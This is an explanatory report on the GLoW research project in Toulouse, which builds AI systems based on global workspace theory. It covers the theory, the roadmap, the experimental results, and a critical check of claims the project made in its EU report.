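# GLoW: Rufin VanRullen's ERC project on global workspace architectures in AI and the brain

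## The theory, the proposal and the grant, 2020–2023

GLoW ("The Global Latent Workspace: Towards AI models of flexible cognition") is a research project in Toulouse, France, led by Rufin VanRullen, a research director at the French national research organisation CNRS. The project builds artificial neural networks modelled on global workspace theory (GWT), a theory of how the human brain shares information among its parts and one of the main scientific accounts of consciousness. VanRullen wants to find out whether an AI system organised this way would be more flexible and need less training data, and whether the brain contains anything that matches such a system. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, pays for the project through an Advanced Grant that runs from 2023 to 2028.

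VanRullen came to the subject from neuroscience. He studied mathematics and computer science, wrote a thesis on neural coding and rapid vision, and joined CNRS in 2002 (CNRS, 2023). There he worked for years on brain oscillations, arguing that perception runs in quick cycles, rather like the frames of a video, and later took up deep learning.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory (GWT) in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues turned it into a model of neurons ten years later. The theory is meant to explain how a person can see a thing, name it, remember it and reach for it with no apparent effort, even though the brain handles vision, hearing, memory and movement in largely separate systems.

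*Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen, 2023), which introduced the group's first working model, describes the theory in the form the project uses. The brain contains many specialised modules, each processing one kind of information independently. Attention selects the modules that matter at a given moment, based on how striking their input is (a loud bang) and what the person is trying to do (find the keys). The selected modules pass their information into a shared space, the global workspace, which has a fixed capacity, so they have to compete for entry. The workspace then automatically broadcasts whatever gets in to every module. Baars compared this to a theatre in which the modules are both the actors and the audience, with whichever is on stage performing to all the others.

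According to the theory, broadcast is what a person experiences as being conscious of something. VanRullen and Kanai's *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020) cites recordings of the brain's magnetic fields as support. In some experiments, people consciously perceive a stimulus on one occasion and miss the identical stimulus on another. When they perceive it, a late, all-or-nothing wave of activity appears in frontal regions while sensory regions stay active, a pattern researchers call ignition.

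Other groups use GWT to examine AI systems that weren't designed around it. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, for instance, Huang and Wang (2026) look for workspace-like functions inside ordinary vision-language models. VanRullen instead builds the workspace in from the start.

### Why build one, and the terms involved

In an artificial global workspace, a module is a specialised network, for example for images or text, that researchers usually train beforehand and then freeze, so that its internal settings no longer change. A modality is a kind of input, such as images, text or a list of attributes. A latent space is the space of number vectors in which a network represents its inputs. Similar inputs are close together in this space, so "cat" is nearer to "dog" than to "machine". Paired data are examples in which the same content is available in two modalities, such as an image with its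 caption. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives observations, chooses actions and gets rewards. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward.

Reducing the need for paired data is a large part of the motive. Devillers and colleagues note that OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images to captions, learned from 400 million pairs, and that later systems used more than 4 billion. In his 2024 slides, *Deep Learning & the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen guessed that a child gets far fewer than one million explicitly labelled examples. The comparison is loose, since a child also takes in years of unlabelled sight and sound, but the proposal depends on getting more out of that kind of experience.

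### The roadmap

VanRullen wrote the proposal with Ryota Kanai of Araya, a company in Tokyo. It is an opinion paper with no experiments, released as a preprint in 2020 and published in *Trends in Neurosciences* in 2021. VanRullen and Kanai argue that every component of an artificial workspace already exists separately, and that their contribution is to select components and propose a way to join them. They call the result the global latent workspace (GLW), and they expect that "some of the details will likely be flawed".

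The builder starts with two or more pretrained modules, such as networks for vision, language, memory or motor control. The choice of modules determines what the whole system can do. Networks that only classify their inputs could suffice in theory, but VanRullen and Kanai prefer to include some that can also generate an image, a sentence or a movement from the latent space. Otherwise, the workspace could not affect behaviour or produce a mental image.

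The modules' latent spaces have nothing in common at first, so the system has to learn to translate between them. Here the roadmap borrows from machine translation. Engineers had shown that a network can learn to translate between two languages without any matched sentences, by translating from one to the other and back and checking that the original returns. This training requirement is cycle-consistency. In the notation of Devillers and colleagues, an encoder $e$ carries a vector from a module into the workspace and a decoder $d$ carries it out again. For an image vector $x$, a vision module $v$ and a text module $t$, training pushes the system towards

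$$d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))) = x$$

The error depends on $x$ alone, so the system can train on images without captions. But a wrong translation can also satisfy the equation, as when a system turns pictures of cats into "dog" and "dog" back into pictures of cats. VanRullen and Kanai rely on geometry to find the right match. Languages describe the same world, so their latent spaces should have similar shapes, and they expect something similar to hold between vision and language, for example. They also recommend adding paired data wherever they exist.

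All translations pass through a single shared latent space, which is amodal (not tied to any one modality). VanRullen and Kanai expect it to need about as many dimensions as one module's latent space, perhaps more, but far fewer than all the modules' latent spaces combined. This bottleneck is their version of the limited capacity in GWT.

Something must then choose what enters. The roadmap takes its mechanism from the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The workspace emits a query, a vector that reflects the current task, and each module emits a key, a vector that reflects what it has to offer. VanRullen's slides give the rule as

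$$\text{Attention} = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T})$$

Multiplying the query $Q$ by the keys $K$ produces one matching score per module, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. In the 2020 text, modules are either connected or disconnected, whereas softmax gives graded weights. A module with an especially striking input can use a "master key" to enter the workspace regardless of the query. VanRullen and Kanai did not settle how the system should learn to produce good keys and queries, but they list several possible training goals, including an agent's reward and the ability to predict itself.

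Once attention has connected a module to the workspace, the workspace makes an internal copy of the module's latent vector and immediately translates it into the latent space of every other module. This is how the GLW broadcasts information. The translations are available to all modules, but only modules connected at that moment act on them.

### From seeing a tiger to thinking about it

VanRullen and Kanai illustrate the design with a tiger. When the vision module recognises the animal, the module's latent vector enters the workspace, where it is translated simultaneously into the language module's vector for the word "tiger" and a motor plan for running away. The agent runs if the motor module is connected and says "tiger" if the speech module is connected. If neither is connected, it does nothing, though both translations are still present in the workspace.

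The link between the sight and the word is an example of semantic grounding, in which a representation gets its meaning from its connections to other domains. This grounding works in both directions. VanRullen argues that the words in language models lack such connections, and *C3PO = Language + Vision + Robotics* (VanRullen, 2024) uses "chocolate" as an example. A language model learns the word from its neighbours in text, such as "cake" and "melted", while people also connect it to sight, touch and memory. He holds that attaching a vision network to a finished language model does not fix this, because language has to be built on grounding from the beginning. The project relies on this premise, which is disputable.

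The link between the sight and the plan to run is an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the possible actions that an object or event offers an observer.

Grounding and affordance follow automatically once something enters the workspace, but deliberate thought is slower because each step needs a fresh act of attention. By connecting modules one after another, the system could apply one module's skill to another's content and so perform operations that no single module can. VanRullen and Kanai link this to "System 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for slow, effortful reasoning. A world model, a network that predicts what will follow an action, would be an especially useful module. Faced with the tiger, the system could use it to predict the result of running, then of standing still, and only then connect the motor module.

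VanRullen and Kanai predict in the roadmap that every module connected to a GLW should get better at its own job, particularly on inputs unlike its training data. In the brain, the internal copies should correspond to neurons that prefer one modality but respond strongly to meaning. These neurons should be able to fire without a stimulus in that modality, but only when the whole workspace ignites. VanRullen and Kanai also ask, but do not answer, how many modules must be combined to count as a global workspace. The question matters for the project's early work because the first working model had two modules and left out competition between them.

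### The grant and its promises

VanRullen had held one ERC grant, from 2014 to 2019, when he applied to the 2022 Advanced Grant call for established researchers. CNRS reported that the ERC funded 218 of 1,647 proposals, for a total of €544 million. The average across the call was about €2.5 million per grant, which was also the normal ceiling for a five-year project. CNRS hosts GLoW under grant number 101096017. The ERC placed GLoW in panel SH4, part of its social sciences and humanities section. GLoW was the only one of CNRS's twelve winning projects in that section.

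The European Union's research database gives the official objective under the heading CORDIS's *AI-based architecture for robust and flexible cognition*. Much of it repeats the abstract of the 2020 paper word for word. One small difference is that deep learning had reached "near human-level performance" on many tasks in 2020, and by the time of the grant the "near" had gone. The new part is a set of commitments:

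- VanRullen undertakes to build GLW systems "of growing complexity". Readers can check this by counting the modules, asking whether attention really selects among them, and seeing how far the data move beyond toy images.
- He will "evaluate their correspondence with brain networks". That calls for a comparison between a GLW model and brain recordings. Finding brain regions that respond to meaning in any modality would be a step on the way.
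- The project will provide "an explicit evaluation of the Global Workspace Theory". This is the hardest to check, since the objective names no result that would count against GWT. A GLW that performs well would show that the design is useful, which is some distance from showing that the brain uses it.

The objective also includes System 2 AI, to be reached by combining operations in sequence, and "next-generation AI", which is too vague to test. French announcements added frugality, as when Jaffrézou (2023), in *Rufin VanRullen, winner of an ERC Advanced 2022*, wrote of "more robust, flexible and frugal cognition". Frugality is easy to measure by counting the paired examples a system needs.

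### People and shared money

VanRullen's group is small, with three doctoral students and one postdoc listed on the CV he submitted for another funding bid, VanRullen, Asher and colleagues (2023), *C3-PO*. The group works at CerCo, a brain and cognition research centre in Toulouse run by CNRS and the university. Benjamin Devillers and Léopold Maytié wrote the early workspace papers with VanRullen, and Alexandre Arnold of Airbus AI Research joined them for the first reinforcement-learning study, Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024), *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*. CORDIS's summary of the first two years also lists Nicolas Kuske, Roland Bertin-Johannet and Hugo Chateau-Laurent for modelling and Mitja Nikolaus for the brain scans. Nicholas Asher, a linguist at the Toulouse computer science institute IRIT, co-authored the brain-scan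 work.

Recruitment has gone on for most of the grant. VanRullen's first advert, *Postdoc/PhD positions in Toulouse (France)*, was for several people by autumn 2023. It named as outside advisers Kanai and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and DeepMind, who had published a computer architecture based on GWT in 2006. VanRullen's project page, *ERC Advanced GLoW*, again offered several posts for autumn 2025, with two-year postdoc contracts renewable for a third or fourth year. CNRS's *Postdoc in Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* was for only twelve months from October 2026, probably because the grant ends in 2028.

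ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, also funds VanRullen through a research chair, which was already supporting him when he and Kanai wrote the roadmap. Since 2024 he has shared a larger ANITI chair, C3-PO ("Cobots with Conversation, Cognition & Perception"), with Asher, the vision researcher Thomas Serre of Brown University and the roboticist Olivier Stasse of the Toulouse laboratory LAAS. Like GLoW, C3-PO runs until 2028, and its goal of robots with grounded perception, language and action overlaps heavily with GLoW's.

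Credit for the results is therefore hard to divide. *Multimodal Dreaming* (Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen, 2025) acknowledges the ERC grant, an ANITI chair, a French national research grant called COCOBOT and a robotics programme of the Occitanie region. Devillers and colleagues posted their first model in June 2023, about two months after CNRS announced the award, so much of that work probably predates the funding. The official list of publications also extends beyond the project's subject. Of the eight papers CORDIS lists under *The Global Latent Workspace*, two are about building a workspace, two are about decoding brain scans, and the other four deal with synchronised or wave-like activity in neural networks and with machine-made sketches.

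## Learning a shared representation and reusing it, 2023–2024

Devillers and colleagues published the project's first working model in a journal in 2024. It is a simplified version of the system in the roadmap, with one frozen module for images, one for language, and a workspace between them. They wanted to know how many paired examples such a system needs and whether the workspace itself contributes anything.

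### How the model works

The image module is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector, here 12 numbers, and learns to rebuild the image from it. The language input comes in two versions. The easier one, which Devillers and colleagues call proto-language, is a list of an object's attributes, such as its position and colour, written as numbers. The harder one is an English sentence. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns the sentence into 768 numbers, and a second autoencoder compresses these to 12.

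Each module has its own encoder into the workspace and its own decoder out of it. These small four-layer networks are the only parts still being trained at this stage. The workspace also has 12 dimensions, in line with the guess in the roadmap that it would be about as large as one module's latent space.

The encoders and decoders are trained on four objectives. In the table, $x$ is the image module's vector for a scene and $y$ is the language module's vector for the same scene. As before, $e$ stands for an encoder and $d$ for a decoder, with $v$ for vision and $t$ for text.

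| Objective | What training aims for | Needs paired data? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $d_t(e_v(x)) \approx y$ and $d_v(e_t(y)) \approx x$ | Yes |
| Contrastive alignment | $\cos(e_v(x_i), e_t(y_j)) \approx 1$ if $i = j$, otherwise $\approx 0$ | Yes |
| Demi-cycle | $d_v(e_v(x)) \approx x$ and $d_t(e_t(y)) \approx y$ | No |
| Full cycle | $d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))) \approx x$, and the same starting from $y$ | No |

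For translation, an image vector goes into the workspace and comes out as a text vector, and the loss measures its distance from the correct one. Contrastive alignment trains the workspace vectors of an image and its own description to point in the same direction, and those of an image and a different image's description to be at right angles. The demi-cycle sends a vector into the workspace and straight back to its original module, to check that its content survives. The full cycle is the cycle-consistency described in the roadmap, a round trip through the other modality.

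The total loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_{tr}\mathcal{L}_{tr} + \alpha_{cont}\mathcal{L}_{cont} + \alpha_{dcy}\mathcal{L}_{dcy} + \alpha_{cy}\mathcal{L}_{cy}$$

Setting a weight to zero removes that objective. Devillers and colleagues used this to build reduced models and see what each objective contributes.

A few labelled pairs are enough to rule out many of the wrong translations that cycle training allows, such as swapping cats and dogs. Suppose a system has to match the letters {a, b, c} to the numbers {1, 2, 3}. Any one-to-one matching passes the cycle test, but once the system learns from labelled pairs that a goes with 1 and c with 3, only 2 is left for b. The experiments measure how few pairs the system needs.

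### What counts as a workspace

Devillers and colleagues require a workspace to have alignment and broadcast. Alignment means that both encoders map the same content to similar workspace vectors. Broadcast means that decoders can send the content back to every module.

Training a model only on translation does not force its image and text representations to align. The model can learn image-to-text and text-to-image translation as two separate pipelines, each with its own middle layer. Training only on contrastive alignment produces a shared space, but no trained decoders to turn its representations back into images or text. The encoders may also discard details of a scene, since they only need enough to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones.

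The objectives partly support one another. Translation requires the image decoder to produce $x$ from the text's workspace vector, and the demi-cycle requires it to produce $x$ from the image's workspace vector. The simplest way to satisfy both is to make the two vectors equal. When Devillers and colleagues trained a model on these two objectives alone, alignment improved but stayed weaker than with explicit contrastive training.

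This definition leaves out competition for entry to the workspace, which is a large part of GWT. Devillers and colleagues acknowledge the omission, which they link to having only two modalities. One modality enters at a time, and the experimenter chooses which. Experiments with this first model can therefore test the value of a shared space and of broadcast, but not of competition. The group added a selection mechanism later, in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (2026).

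### How many pairs it saves

Most of the tests use data the researchers generated themselves. Simple Shapes has 500,000 images, each 32 pixels square, of an egg shape, a triangle or a diamond on a black background. The shape varies in size, position, rotation and colour. A program uses these attributes to write a sentence describing each image, varying the word order and synonyms, so a diamond may be called a "kite". Devillers and colleagues based the program's rules on 100 descriptions they had collected from people. The second dataset, Factory, has 200,000 images of a table in a factory hall, made with a robot simulator. Only the table's position, rotation and colour change.

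For each run on Simple Shapes, the researchers gave the model between 50 and 500,000 of the pairs and supplied the rest of the data unpaired. They compared models trained with the cycle objectives to models trained on pairs alone.

On Simple Shapes with attribute lists, a model trained with cycles on 5,000 pairs translated about as well as a purely supervised model trained on 30,000, a sixfold reduction in the pairs needed. With English sentences, the reduction was 4.5-fold. On Factory, it was 4.3-fold for sentences and about sevenfold for attribute lists, the latter measured at 200 pairs, where the benefit was greatest. About 50,000 unpaired examples would have been enough on Simple Shapes and about 10,000 on Factory, since adding more stopped helping.

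These savings are real, but the experimental data made them easier to achieve than ordinary data would. The unpaired images and sentences come from the same 500,000 scenes, so every image has an exact description in the dataset, even though the two aren't labeled as a match. Photographs and text gathered separately don't correspond this way, and cycle training would probably work less well on them.

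Devillers and colleagues also gave the text module extra supervision by training it to predict the object's attributes from the sentence. On Simple Shapes, they gave this prediction a million times the weight of the autoencoder's usual objective. The count of image–text pairs is still correct, because these labels pair sentences with attributes rather than images. But the labels organised the text module's latent space around the properties visible in the images before the workspace started to learn.

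The saving in pairs comes from cycle training, which can benefit a model without a workspace. The 4.3-fold figure on Factory comes from a model trained only on translation and full cycles. That model doesn't meet the researchers' own criterion for a workspace, because its encoders are not aligned. The saving therefore supports cycle training, which the roadmap took from machine translation, but is little evidence for GWT.

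### What the workspace adds

The case for the workspace depends on what a system can do with the shared representation after learning it. Devillers and colleagues tested this with an odd-one-out game. Each round has three images. Two share at least one attribute, such as colour, and the other differs from both in every attribute. The researchers froze the encoders and trained a small classifier to pick the odd one out from the encoded vectors.

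On images, models with and without a workspace did about equally well. With roughly 10,000 pairs or more, all of them beat a network whose encoder had learned only from the game. Devillers and colleagues then replaced some or all of the images with descriptions, without retraining the classifier. Only the models with a workspace still worked properly; the accuracy of the others dropped sharply, though it stayed above the one-in-three chance level. The researchers suspect that these other models had learned to choose whichever vector was farthest from the other two, which partly works even when the encoders are not aligned.

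They also tested whether the workspace encodes an object's shape. In one version, a simple linear classifier reads the shape from a workspace vector. The other compares an image with the average vector of 100 captions for each shape and picks the closest, much as CLIP does, so it needs no trained classifier. The average can be taken before or after the captions enter the workspace. All the models had the full 500,000 pairs.

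| Training objectives | Classifier, images | Classifier, text | Captions averaged before the workspace | Captions averaged inside the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 99.9% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 98.6% |
| Translation and contrastive | 99.0% | 99.2% | 74.0% | 97.5% |
| Contrastive only | 89.6% | 91.8% | 59.5% | 87.2% |

Adding translation, which brings in the decoders, gives the biggest improvement in every column. The contrastive model can often identify matching pairs by colour and position without representing shape accurately, but a decoder has to reproduce the whole scene, including shape. Adding the cycles helps less, which makes sense when pairs are plentiful.

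Because coloured shapes are easy to model, Devillers and colleagues also tried COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five captions each. They used an existing vision network, ResNet-50, and an existing text encoder. Neither can turn vectors back into images or sentences, so they measured retrieval, which is how well the system finds the right caption for a photograph among many candidates, or the right photograph for a caption. The full model did better than the contrastive-only model, even though it used only 20% of the pairs for its supervised objectives.

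In a final test, with all the COCO pairs available for training, a linear classifier used the workspace vectors to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. It was right 55.7% of the time with the full model and 50.3% with the contrastive one. Devillers and colleagues describe this as generalisation outside the training domain. The workspace had been trained on COCO, but its vision module, ResNet-50, had been trained on ImageNet, so the score is better read as a measure of how much of the module's existing knowledge the workspace preserves. It preserves more with broadcast than without it. The comparison doesn't include ResNet-50 on its own, so it doesn't support the roadmap's prediction that connecting a module to the workspace would improve the module's performance on its own task.

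### The claims in the official report

The project's report to the EU, published on CORDIS, gives the reduction as "5 to 10 times less labelled data", which is more favourable than the 4 to 7 times in the published paper. VanRullen's slides from November 2023, *Brain-inspired multimodal deep learning*, had given it as "x7". None of the paper's comparisons reaches ten, and both results with English sentences fall below five.

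The second claim is more misleading. According to CORDIS, the workspace representation gave "improved performance compared with state-of-the-art multimodal AI systems like CLIP" on classification. But the comparison was with the contrastive-only model in the table above, which Devillers and colleagues built themselves and call "CLIP-like". That model shares CLIP's training objective, but not its size or the scale of its training data. The comparisons on shapes, COCO and ImageNet all use this small model, and the appendices add no test against CLIP itself.

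Using a stand-in for CLIP is sensible because comparing two models of similar size, trained on the same data, shows what broadcast adds to contrastive training. A comparison with CLIP itself would not show this. But the experiment can't show that the workspace outperforms CLIP, or that its advantage would last at CLIP's scale.

### Moving a policy from one modality to another

The odd-one-out classifier learned from images and then worked on text. Maytié and colleagues tried the same thing with an agent that has to act. They trained a workspace on images and attribute lists, froze it, and then trained a policy on workspace vectors with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the policy $\pi$ learns from attribute lists, it chooses each action $a$ by

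$$a = \pi(e_{attr}(o^{attr}))$$

where $o^{attr}$ is the current list and $e_{attr}$ is its encoder. At test time the researchers supply an image vector $o^v$ instead:

$$a = \pi(e_v(o^v))$$

The policy doesn't change. This works only if the two encoders put the same situation in nearly the same place in the workspace and the workspace vector contains what the task needs. Maytié and colleagues ran the test from attributes to images and from images to attributes.

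They used two environments. In Simple Shapes, the agent moves a shape by one pixel at a time or rotates it by a small angle, until it is in the centre of the image and points upwards. The reward at each step is

$$r = -\text{distance} - 10 \times \text{angle}$$

with the distance in pixels and the angle in radians, so the agent loses less by getting into position quickly.

In Factory, a simulated robot starts near the middle of the hall, facing a random direction, and has to reach the table. It can turn and move up to 5 centimetres per step. The reward has the same form, with the distance to the table in metres and the angle by which the robot is facing away from it. Hitting a wall or another object subtracts 10,000 points and ends the attempt. The two modalities are unequal here, because the attribute list always gives the positions of the robot and the table, while the camera shows only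 what is in front of the robot.

The researchers compared the workspace with four alternatives. One was a policy trained directly on a single module's vectors, which gives a rough ceiling for performance. Two were reduced workspaces, one without the cycle objectives and one trained on contrastive alignment alone, again as a stand-in for CLIP. The last was AVAE, an earlier design for transferring policies between vision and sound, which the researchers adapted to images and attributes. Each multimodal system learned from either all the available pairs or a fraction of them, a quarter in Factory and a hundredth in Simple Shapes.

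When policies were tested on the modality they had trained on and there were many pairs, both the full workspace and the version without cycles performed close to the ceiling. AVAE came close only in Simple Shapes, and the contrastive model did poorly in both environments. In Factory, a policy that received images through the full workspace did better than one trained directly on the image module's vectors, and it nearly matched policies given the attributes. Maytié and colleagues call this multimodal grounding. It probably happened because learning to translate images into attributes had taught the image encoder to emphasize position and angle, which the robot needs. With few pairs, every system except the full workspace performed worse in at least one modality.

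The full workspace did best when the modality changed. Its policies performed almost as well on the new modality as on the old one, in both directions, in both environments and with few or many pairs. AVAE's policies did so only in Simple Shapes with all the pairs, and those of the contrastive model and the workspace without cycles did not in any setting. The Simple Shapes results showed a similar pattern with another learning algorithm, A2C.

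The workspace without cycles failed even with all the pairs, so cycle training did more here than reduce the need for pairs. The failure is surprising because this workspace had both translation and contrastive alignment. Maytié and colleagues suggest in their summary that supervised training is enough in Simple Shapes when pairs are plentiful, which fits the results within one modality but not the transfer results. One possible reason for the failure is that contrastive alignment compares only the directions of vectors, whereas a policy also responds to their lengths. Combined with translation, the demi-cycle pushes the vectors to match in both direction and length. However, the two cycle objectives were removed together, so the results don't show which one mattered.

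CORDIS reports the zero-shot transfer accurately but again lists CLIP among the methods the workspace improves on, although the comparison was with the small contrastive model.

The transfer result is the strongest evidence from this period that a shared workspace offers something separate translators don't easily provide. But the environments are so simple that a handful of numbers fully describes each one, and one of the two "senses" is that exact list of numbers, which no real robot would receive. "Zero-shot" also applies only to the policy. The workspace had already learned from paired images and attributes of the same environment, so the agent never had to interpret an unfamiliar kind of scene. The policy also reacts to each observation without considering what might follow. Maytié and colleagues later added a world model to the workspace for that purpose in *Multimodal Dreaming*.

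## Planning, step-by-step operations and attention, 2025–2026

The policies from the 2024 transfer study could not look ahead. In 2025 and 2026 the Toulouse group worked on this and on other parts of the roadmap missing from the first model, using separate systems. One has a world model, another applies an operation several times in a row, and a third learns which inputs to let into the workspace.

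### GW-Dreamer

In *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié and colleagues built GW-Dreamer. It combines a global workspace with the method of Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning system whose agent trains inside a world model. The task is again to move a shape to the centre of a small image and turn it upright.

The earlier models kept an image's workspace vector separate from the attribute list's. GW-Dreamer fuses the two into a single state:

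$$z = \tanh(\alpha_v z_v + \alpha_{attr} z_{attr})$$

The weights $\alpha_v$ and $\alpha_{attr}$ are never negative and add up to one, and the tanh function keeps every number in $z$ between −1 and 1. A new training objective requires the decoders to recover both modules' vectors from $z$, whatever the weights. If the weights are equal and the inputs disagree, the workspace holds a compromise. When the researchers combined an image of a shape with attributes giving a different size and colour, the shape in the decoded picture had an intermediate size and colour. In GWT, the two inputs would compete and one would win, but GW-Dreamer has no such competition because the researchers fix both weights at 0.5 once the workspace is trained.

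The world model is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from one step to the next. From the current workspace state $z_t$ and an action $a_t$, it predicts the next state $z_{t+1}$, the reward and whether the episode is over. It never has to predict pixels. With the workspace frozen, training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment with its current policy, and the system stores what happened.
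2. The world model trains on these records.
3. The policy trains in simulated episodes. Only the starting state comes from a real observation. After that, the policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the policy responds to the prediction.

This is planning only in a loose sense, because the simulation takes place during training and the trained agent picks each action directly. The agent in the roadmap's tiger example would instead simulate its options before it moved.

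Maytié and colleagues measured how many steps in the real environment each system needed to reach 75% of the best return any system achieved, counting a random agent's return as zero.

| System | World model | Workspace | Steps needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, images only | No | No | 1,000,000 |
| PPO, both modules' vectors | No | No | 400,000 |
| PPO, workspace | No | Yes | 200,000 |
| Dreamer | Yes | No | 200,000 |
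| Dreamer, both modules' vectors | Yes | No | 200,000 |
| GW-Dreamer | Yes | Yes | 20,000 |

Adding either a workspace or a world model to PPO with both modules' vectors halves the number of steps, and adding both cuts it to a twentieth. This may be because a workspace state is easy to predict, as it has only 10 numbers, organised around the attributes that determine the reward. The Dreamer versions may also differ from GW-Dreamer in the design of their world models, and the paper doesn't separate the two explanations. Using compressed vectors can't explain the result, since one of the Dreamer versions also used them.

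The count also excludes the workspace's pretraining on images and attributes sampled at random from the same environment, whereas standard Dreamer has to learn what the images contain during training. Random sampling works here because it easily covers every position and angle. Maytié and colleagues expect that a more complex environment would need data collected by an expert. Their error bands show variation along each learning curve, not between repeated training runs, so it is unclear how stable the figure of 20,000 is.

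They then took away either the images or the attributes from the trained agents. Performance collapsed for both Dreamer versions and for PPO with both modules' vectors. The two systems with a workspace stayed above the 75% criterion and close to their usual performance. The researchers helped these two systems by manually shifting all the weight to the remaining modality. The workspace had also received single inputs during pretraining, while the other systems had always received both. A fairer comparison would have included a version of Dreamer that sometimes lost an input during training.

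According to CORDIS, these agents "outperform state-of-the-art model-based RL methods, like DreamerV3". Maytié and colleagues cite that version of Dreamer, and GW-Dreamer does learn faster and cope better with a missing input. But in the first version of their preprint, from February 2025, they write that GW-Dreamer's final return is slightly lower than Dreamer's, so the CORDIS claim is wrong about final performance. They also list the single, relatively simple test environment as a limitation, although their introduction mentions two environments.

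An agent can also predict abstract states without a workspace. Zenke Lab announced Dreamer-CDP in *New paper* (2026), a version of Dreamer that predicts its next internal representation instead of the next image. It matched standard Dreamer on Crafter, a Minecraft-inspired environment that tests exploration and long-term reasoning. Crafter is much harder than centring a shape, and GW-Dreamer has no comparable result.

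### Movement as a modality

GW-Dreamer's workspace contains images and attributes, but not actions. In *Sensorimotor Affordances in a Global Latent Workspace*, Kuske and VanRullen (2025) connected a vision module to a movement module through a workspace. They trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent to play Obstacle Tower, a 3D game of running, jumping and solving puzzles, and recorded 850,000 pairs, each an image and the action the agent took. They then trained the workspace on these pairs with the same four objectives as the 2024 model.

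The workspace produced the agent's actual movement from an image 74% of the time. Kuske and VanRullen did not report a chance level for this figure, which matters because some actions, such as jumping, were much rarer than others. Images that called for similar movements also formed clearer groups in the workspace than in the vision module, except for rotation. Translation from movement to vision worked less well. The agent's actual action codes produced blurry pictures, but slightly altered codes produced recognisable scenes, showing more depth ahead for moving forward and walls for moving backward.

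These are affordances only in a narrow sense, because the workspace learned which action one trained agent chose, not every action the scene allowed. It also does not control the agent. Kuske and VanRullen call it "an encoder-decoder structure rather than a fully integrated agent".

### Adding by repeated steps

In the roadmap's account, deliberate thought depends on chaining the operations of different modules. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen tested this with single-digit addition in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025). They cite experiments by Sackur and Dehaene suggesting that people can carry out isolated operations unconsciously but need conscious control to chain them.

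Their system has an input module that sees one of the two numbers, an increment module that adds one, and an output module that gives the answer. A small recurrent network, the router, receives the other number and sets three gates that control how much each module contributes. If $w_t$ is the workspace's content at step $t$,

$$w_t = g_V\,e_V(V_t) + g_O\,O_t + g_D\,e_D(D_t)$$

where $V_t$ is the input module's state, $O_t$ is the result of incrementing the previous content, and $D_t$ is the output module's state. The gates $g_V$, $g_O$ and $g_D$ add up to one. For 3 + 2, the router receives the 3 and the input module sees the 2. With each gate fully open or fully closed, the calculation runs as follows:

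| Step | Open gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | 2 enters the workspace |
| 2 | Increment | 3 |
| 3 | Increment | 4 |
| 4 | Increment | 5 |
| 5 | Output | The system answers 5 |

The system keeps only the last digit of a sum, so 9 + 2 gives 1. It runs for 20 steps, and training rewards it for giving the right answer early.

In the simpler version, each digit is a list of ten numbers, with a one in the digit's position and zeros elsewhere. The increment module moves the one to the next position. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen designed all the modules by hand, so only the router had to learn. It found the right sequence for every combination, reaching 100% accuracy.

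The harder version uses images of handwritten digits. The researchers first trained a workspace to connect the images to the digits' identities. They then trained the increment module from scratch while supplying the correct gate sequence. Finally, they froze the module and let the router learn the sequence. Accuracy was 90.0%. The router often kept incrementing after it had answered, which filled the workspace with meaningless content but didn't count against the answer.

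To test generalisation, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen left some of the router's numbers out of training. In one test, the system trained on adding 1 through 7 and then had to add 9. They compared it with a small Transformer and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. The workspace system had fewer parameters (adjustable internal values) and did significantly better in every condition except training on 1 through 7 and testing on 8. The other two networks did worse the further the test number was from the training numbers.

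The workspace system had a large advantage in this comparison because the researchers used the version with hand-designed modules. Its increment operation was ready-made and correct for every digit, so the router only had to learn how many times to use it. The LSTM and the Transformer had to learn addition from examples. A fairer test would give all three systems the increment operation or make all three learn it. The digit-image system learned to increment, but the researchers didn't include it in these tests.

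The result still suggests that dividing up the work helps, since the router is itself an LSTM and generalised well when it only had to choose which module to use. Its behaviour also looks like counting. Its response time grew in proportion to the number it had to add, while the LSTM and Transformer that worked alone settled on an answer at once.

The router is a limited model of attention, however, because it receives the number to add but no information about the contents of the workspace or the modules. It therefore can't adjust to an unexpected intermediate result. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest making the gates depend on those contents.

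### Choosing what enters

The group's attention mechanism depends on content. In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, accepted for the ICANN 2026 conference, Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues replace GW-Dreamer's fixed weights with learned ones, using the queries and keys from the roadmap.

The system first fuses all the inputs with equal weights to get a provisional state $z_{init}$. It then computes a query from this state, a key from each modality's workspace vector $z_i$, and a weight from how well the two match:

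$$q = Q z_{init}, \qquad k_i = K z_i, \qquad s_i = k_i \cdot q, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Only $Q$ and $K$ need training. If an image scores 2 and a text scores 0, the image gets a weight of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88, and the text gets about 0.12. Fusing the inputs with these new weights gives the final workspace state. This is a soft form of competition, since more weight for one input means less for the others, but inputs with low scores still contribute.

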